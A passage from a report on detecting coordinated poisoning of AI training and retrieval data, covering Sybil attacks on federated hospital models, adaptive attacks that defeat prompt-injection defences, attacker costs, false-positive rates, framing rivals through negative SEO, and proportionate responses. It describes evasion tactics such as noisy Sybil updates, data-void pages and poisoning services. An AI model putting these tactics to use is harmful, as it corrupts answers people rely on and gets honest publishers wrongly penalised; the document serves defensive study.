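*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) demonstrates a further weakness of similarity-based signals, using hospitals. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients' data and sends back only the changes to the model. A server combines these changes, so an attacker who registers fake hospitals can influence the result.

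The researchers simulated ten hospitals using real records of 546,028 admissions. The model predicted which patients would die in hospital. One of the defences, FoolsGold, reduces the weight of participants whose updates are too similar, on the theory that Sybils with a common goal will resemble one another more than honest participants do.

When all the Sybils sent the same random update, FoolsGold gave their updates no weight. The model's AUC was 0.888 even when Sybils made up 60% of the participants, compared with 0.889 without an attack. When each Sybil added its own random noise, the honest hospitals' updates were more alike than the Sybils' because the hospitals were learning from similar patients, so FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight instead. With only five Sybils, the attackers' share of the total weight rose from about a third to 100% within 16 rounds, and the AUC fell to 0.464,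 slightly worse than guessing.

The same reversal could happen with documents if planted pages differ more than honest rewrites of one agency report do.

Other defences failed under different conditions. This table shows the results with ten Sybils and ten hospitals:

| Differences among the Sybils | Taking the median of the updates | Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours | FoolsGold |
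|---|---|---|---|
| None | Failed | Failed | Held |
| Small | Failed | Held | Held |
| Large | Weakened | Held | Failed |

The most successful defence combined two different kinds of check. The first admitted only hospitals with a credential from a licensing authority, which kept out every Sybil. It couldn't stop real hospitals from sending bad updates, and when the two largest did so, the AUC averaged 0.411. Adding the second check, the median rule, raised the average to 0.893. The median works only if attackers are a minority, and the credential check prevented them from becoming a majority with fake identities.

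Web publishers have no licensing board, so a crawler can't use this defence. A company's document store or a professional forum could, because it can verify its members.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

FoolsGold would have looked excellent if the researchers had tested it only against identical Sybils. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how common this problem is. It examines 12 defences that try to stop users or hidden instructions from making a language model misbehave. Most of the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also ran a contest with over 500 human participants, who found a successful attack in every scenario tested.

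Those defences examine content, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to detectors that use dates or links, but the criticism of the testing does. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing a defence against a fixed set of old attacks reveals little, because a real attacker will study the defence and change strategy. A defence should have to withstand attackers who know its design and have plenty of computing power.

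This standard needs one adjustment for content-blind signals. Nasr and colleagues deliberately avoid limiting the attacker's resources because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much it hinders the attacker. But an attacker with unlimited accounts, old domains and years to spare could evade almost any content-blind detector, so nearly every detector would fail such a test. It is more useful to measure the resources that evasion requires. A test should give the attacker full knowledge of the detector and vary the number of accounts, the money and the time available. At each level of resources, it should hold the false-positive rate fixed and report both recall and how often the AI system repeats the planted claim. The second measure matters because an attacker may escape detection only by making the attack too weak to work.

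Few detectors for AI inputs have been tested against an attacker who adapts to them. GuardRAG has, but Pathak and Sharma's retrieval-time detector has not.

### Does it help to keep the signals secret?

The hospital experiment suggests that keeping the choice of defence secret has some value. No single amount of noise defeated all three defences in the table, so an attacker who didn't know which one was in use could easily choose the wrong amount. Tertulino and colleagues note that an attacker who does know can pick the amount that defeats it.

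Attackers can learn by experimenting. They can register accounts that behave in different ways and see which ones survive, at a cost of cents per account. With a chatbot that searches the web, they can publish a page, ask the question and see whether it appears in the answer. Feedback is much slower for training data because a new model may take months to appear, and by then the developer may have changed the filter. A training filter is therefore likely to stay secret longer than a retrieval filter.

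It makes sense for defenders to keep details such as thresholds, test queries and some trusted sites private, and to change them regularly, but they shouldn't rely on the overall design staying secret. Some signals remain useful even when attackers know about them. WhatsApp has described how it uses phone numbers to detect abuse, but an attacker who reads the description still has to obtain the numbers.

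### Which attackers can still afford it?

Content-blind signals are most likely to stop operators who want quick results from a few accounts, on a subject that honest sources already cover. Many spammers fit this description.

Fraudsters have more to gain. A fake airline call centre that overcharges one traveller by $100 can pay for about 1,000 verifications at ten cents each. The fraud would still be profitable if accounts were ten times as expensive. Faster removal or linking posts through the phone numbers these operators have to publish would probably hurt them more.

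A government has the money and can accept the delay. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues estimate that one Russia-based seller of fake engagement took in $265,261 over two years, which is a small sum for a state. A state may not even pay market prices, because the University of Cambridge researchers say that state operators often have their own infrastructure. But an operator who can afford to hide doesn't always do so. The Pravda network's sites shared IP addresses and page code, although separating them would have cost little compared with running the network.

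A poisoning group made up of volunteers doesn't need to buy accounts. If 1,000 members each publish one document from their own account, every account belongs to a real person and may have years of ordinary activity. Sybil detection has no fake accounts to find, and the remaining traces are the documents' common target and perhaps the forum where the members organised.

The cheapest attack is still a single page in a data void, such as Germain's. Combining more tests for coordination doesn't raise its cost.

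## Who is wrongly flagged, and what should follow a flag?

Lowering a detector's threshold could catch more of the patient attackers, but it would also flag more honest publishers. Attacks are so rare that even a good detector will mostly flag innocent material.

Suppose a document store receives a million batches of documents, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,000 of the 999,900 honest batches. Even if it also caught every attack, only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

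| Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Honest batches flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random flagging) | 1% | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 4.2% | 1% | about 4 | 9,999 | 0.04% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The second row uses the recall of Pathak and Sharma's best upload classifier in their hardest test. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged batch would work full-time for about five months and find four attacks.

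Requiring two signals to agree would reduce false flags. If two tests each had a 1% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, only 0.01% of honest batches would fail both. But the errors often aren't independent, because honest coverage of one event can fail tests of timing, shared text and embedding position at once.

### Honest people who act together

Many ordinary activities leave the traces that these detectors look for. Other records can sometimes explain them:

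| Honest activity | What looks suspicious | What might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers print agency copy | The same text on many sites within minutes | A credit to the agency |
| A company sends out a press release | The same text and links on unrelated sites | A link to the original release |
| Newsrooms cover breaking news | A burst of similar documents | Many established outlets publishing at the same time |
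| Volunteers translate an article | Close embeddings in several languages | A link to the original article |
| A library uploads an archive | Hundreds of documents from one account in a day | A catalogue, or a verified institutional account |
| Fans or protesters organise | The same links and hashtags at the same times | Accounts with years of varied activity |

Such an explanation doesn't make copies independent evidence. Attackers can also supply some of these records, as the French Pravda site did when it named its sources.

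One of Google's spam policies prohibits placing outside material on a site mainly to exploit that site's ranking, but it exempts wire services, press release sites and syndicated news. The exemption protects a lot of honest publishing, but the Glassbridge firms also distributed paid press releases.

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, measured how often a detector confuses honest groups with campaigns. They compared ten Twitter campaigns, most of which Twitter had attributed to states, with four ordinary communities: members of the US Congress, British MPs, academic security researchers and randomly chosen users. For each group, they linked accounts that retweeted one another or that did the same thing, such as sharing a web address, within a minute of each other. Their classifier used only the size and shape of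 the resulting networks.

| Test, using a week of activity at a time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns and communities the classifier had trained on | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| New ones, with three communities per campaign | 0.602 | 0.877 |
| New ones, with nine communities per campaign | 0.283 | 0.715 |

By a rough calculation, the last two rows imply a false-positive rate of at least 20%. At 20%, a detector would flag about 200,000 honest batches in the million-batch example.

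Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook an honest community for a campaign. Three coincided with public events: the State of the Union address, a declaration of national emergency and Remembrance Sunday. They found no event to explain the other seven, so switching the detector off during major news would not have prevented most of these errors. They recommend treating coordination as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no decision would lead a platform to suspend legitimate accounts.

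A lack of honest examples can also create a false discovery. An earlier study reported that accounts run by 13 states were deliberately working together. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, tested this claim by comparing those accounts with ordinary users who discussed the same topics at the same time. At first, some states seemed connected; for instance, accounts run by Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed linked to Qatari ones. But ordinary users showed similar patterns, and none of the 197 tests found significant evidence of coordination between states.

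This finding shows why a defender should compare suspicious documents with honest ones on the same subject and date. Compared with a random sample of the web, almost any group of specialists would look coordinated. The finding doesn't prove that the states never cooperated, especially since the researchers chose the ordinary users by hashtag, which may have matched the topics poorly.

### Which groups get the false alarms?

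An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the TeleTwin experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector to catch 80% of the planted channels, then counted how many honest channels it also flagged. The detector that compared meaning flagged at most 0.3% of honest channels when the planted channels posted four campaign messages a day, but 16.6% when they posted only one a day, each in its own style.

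| Honest channels | Flagged for similar meaning, quiet campaign | Flagged for similar wording, during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% | Not reported |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% | 56% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% | Not reported |
| Pro-Russian | 16% | Not reported |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% | 8% |
| Israeli | 0% | 62.5% |

The two columns describe different campaigns, so they don't directly compare the detectors. Still, a test that seems harmless to one side of a conflict can wrongly flag many of its channels under other conditions. The channels most at risk were those that resembled one another, often because they relayed reports from the same agencies.

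The groups were small. Only eight channels were Israeli, so although none of them was wrongly flagged, the true false-positive rate for that group could still be as high as about 31%. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 honest examples from each group. A large crawl has enough documents for this, but someone would have to verify that the examples were honest.

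People persuaded by a campaign may also look like members of it. In the simulated version of TeleTwin, 15 honest channels repeated the claims of one paraphrased campaign in their own words, and the detector flagged 11 of them. It also flagged about half of the other honest channels, so this is only weak evidence that persuaded channels are more likely to be flagged. The risk is still plausible because a campaign succeeds by getting other people to repeat its claims.

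### Volunteers who agree to post false text

The Reddit group behind the story that Donald Trump died of rabies is a harder case because its followers, though coordinated, may mostly be real people with their own accounts.

They weren't trying to fool human readers either. According to AdNews, one post said that JD Vance, aged 205, had infected Trump with a bite that was supposed to give him superpowers. Reddit took no action against the group because it was "clearly satire". DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the claim about the death without the details that made the joke obvious.

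Poison Fountain, the service that feeds deliberate errors to AI crawlers, has a more hostile purpose. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that its operators ask website owners to hide links to its material in their pages. They consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say openly that they want to damage AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes data poisoning as a protest and a security concern, and warns of collateral damage. People who rely on a chatbot's answers may be harmed even if they have no part in the dispute.

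Whether a platform should allow these posts is a separate question from whether an AI system should use them as evidence. A developer can exclude a poisoning forum from a training set using only its web address, without accusing its members of breaking any rule. The address won't identify members when they post elsewhere.

A general rule against organised volunteers would be a mistake. Suppose 1,000 patients on a forum agree to write about a drug's side effect, and 1,000 members of another forum agree to invent one. Both groups use real accounts, write about one subject and post in a burst. Only the patients have 1,000 separate experiences to report, but a system can't detect this difference from timestamps or links. Limiting each forum's combined weight would stop the invented reports from dominating an answer, but it would also undervalue the patients' reports. A medical system should therefore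 look for other evidence before ignoring them.

Companies also organise people and websites to influence chatbots. Robbie Ford, a researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity might count as poisoning or as a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google added this on 15 May 2026 as a clarification of existing rules.

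Those rules often depend on a publisher's purpose, which content-blind signals can't establish. Toya and colleagues note in their study of repeated reposting that behaviour alone can't distinguish between commercial spam, political manipulation and one person's enthusiasm.

### Making an honest rival look guilty

Once a flag has consequences, an attacker can try to get somebody else flagged. The best-known example is in web search. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's penalties for bought and low-quality links led some people in the gambling industry to build such links to their competitors' sites, a practice that became known as negative SEO (search engine optimisation).

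Google responded mainly by reducing the penalty. Its Penguin algorithm, launched in 2012, originally affected a whole site's ranking. In *Penguin nay là một phần của thuật toán cốt lõi*, the Vietnamese version of a Google blog post, Illyes (2016) announced that Penguin would instead devalue the spam itself. If a search engine ignores a bad link, a rival gains nothing by creating it.

Google's *Manual actions report* still lists "unnatural links to your site" as a reason to demote some or all of a site. Site owners can use a disavow tool to ask Google to ignore particular links. Google's *Disavow links to your site* says the company works hard to prevent other sites' actions from harming a website, but that incoming links can sometimes affect Google's opinion of the site.

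Google's public advice has also varied. Rappler reports that John Mueller, a Google analyst, dismissed negative SEO as a meme in March 2021. That October he said Google might distrust a whole site if its systems found a clear pattern of manipulative links. Search Engine Journal nevertheless reports that Mueller advised ignoring hostile links because Google won't count them against a site. None of these accounts gives a measured success rate for such attacks, and Google has an obvious reason to discourage them.

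An attacker could do something similar with AI inputs by surrounding an honest article with reworded copies, so that a clustering detector removes the whole group. This is plausible because GuardRAG lost honest documents to reworded copies. An attacker could also use accounts that a platform already distrusts to link to or repost a rival's content.

Anyone can try to frame a site by linking to it or copying its text, but an outsider can't easily change its server, page code or login history. A defender should therefore treat incoming links and copies as a reason to investigate, and require evidence from things the publisher controls before imposing a penalty. Even this evidence can mislead if somebody has broken into the site.

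The response to a flag also affects how much harm an attacker can do by framing an honest page. Suppose a defender applies Wu's discount for sources with a shared origin and sets the correlation at 0.9. An honest page counts as one source. If an attacker adds nine copies, the group counts as 1.1 sources, so the page's claim loses no support. Removing the group would reduce the claim's support to zero. Framing can still do harm under the discount if the copies cause the defender to group three independent honest pages together, because their combined weight then falls from 3 to about 1.1.

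### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

If a share *p* of a detector's flags are correct, acting on all of them is worthwhile only when:

*p* × harm prevented per attack > (1 − *p*) × cost per honest batch

At a precision of 1%, acting on a flag is justified only if the benefit of preventing an attack is more than 99 times the harm of a mistake. At 0.04%, the benefit has to be about 2,400 times the harm. A short delay might meet this standard, but permanent removal usually won't.

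| Response | Cost to an honest publisher | What an attacker can still do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Small for an archive, large for breaking news | Wait | Training, and uploads to a document store |
| Cap on a cluster's share | Small for copies, larger for independent sources wrongly grouped together | Split the cluster, or target a data void | Both |
| Lower weight | Less influence, especially where there are few other sources | Plant more documents, unless a cap also applies | Both |
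| Warning in the answer | Some loss of trust | Influence readers who ignore it | Retrieval |
| Human review | Waiting time | Benefit from a reviewer's mistakes | Before training or at upload |
| Removal | All visibility in the system | Return under new identities | Training if other sources cover the subject, retrieval only after review |

A cap on documents per cluster is a good default because it doesn't require deciding whether a cluster is malicious. If a chatbot retrieves ten documents and allows at most three from one cluster, a widely copied agency report still reaches the model. An attack like Pathak and Sharma's, which filled all ten places, would be limited to three if the detector recognised the cluster. But in a data void, the other seven documents may not address the question, so the planted claim could still determine the answer.

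A warning is more useful there. It should give a fact that the reader can check, such as "All the pages supporting this appeared last month on one site." The wording "This may be manipulation" would be an accusation, and in the example above it would be wrong 99% of the time. The warning should appear in the answer, because telling only the model may not be enough, as Luo and colleagues found with their provenance tags.

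Developers can be more willing to remove documents from training data, since losing one page out of billions rarely matters and they can't attach a warning to something a model has already learned. But if the wrongly flagged documents come mainly from one language or community, removing them may make the model's answers worse in that language or about that community until the developer trains a replacement. Before removing flagged documents, a developer should check how much would remain on each subject and in each language.

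In retrieval, an operator can apply a decision only to the questions where a problem appears and reverse it within hours. A reviewer can't approve every answer, but can check groups that the system flags repeatedly.

Responses can also work in stages. Suppose the detector with perfect recall flags about 10,100 batches, and the store caps their influence immediately. A second, independent test then catches 90% of the attacks and flags 5% of the honest batches. This leaves a reviewer with 90 attacks and about 500 honest batches, so about 15% of the cases are real attacks. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 49 hours, instead of 840 for all the batches first flagged. The ten attacks the second test missed would remain under the cap.

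Google adopted a milder response in Europe. According to medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026), publishers had complained that Google's policy on borrowed site reputation cost them advertising revenue. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that the change took effect on 30 August for users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein.

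In these 30 countries, Google may separate pages that break this policy from the main site and rank them on their own merits, instead of demoting them as it still can elsewhere. The pages then stop benefiting from the main site's reputation but receive no added punishment. A RAG system could treat sponsored sections or user comments the same way.

### Telling the publisher

A publisher can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about. When a human reviewer at Google demotes a site, the company tells the owner the type of problem and which parts of the site are affected. The owner can fix the problem and request another review, which usually takes days or weeks. A recent buyer can explain that the previous owner caused the problem. Under the site reputation policy, some publishers can then take a dispute to mediation.

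However, the notices cover only manual actions, and Google says its algorithms find and remove most spam automatically. An AI developer that relied on automatic flags would need a notice system that covers them too.

A developer could let publishers check whether a filter had excluded their domains from the training data. It would have to do this before training starts, because restoring a page afterwards won't change the finished model. A retrieval operator could restore a document during an appeal, perhaps with a cap on its influence.

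A useful notice would name the affected pages and the kind of evidence, such as a shared server or matching publication times. The publisher could then respond with an agency contract, an archive catalogue or an explanation of who runs the sites. A publisher that had been framed could point out copies it didn't create.

Notices also help attackers learn which identities a detector has found. An operator can limit this by sending notices in batches, so an attacker can't easily connect a flag to a particular change in behaviour. Requiring publishers to prove their legal identity would make false appeals harder, but it would exclude people who publish anonymously for their own safety. Anonymous publishers need another way to appeal, such as proving that they control the site and explaining where their material came from.
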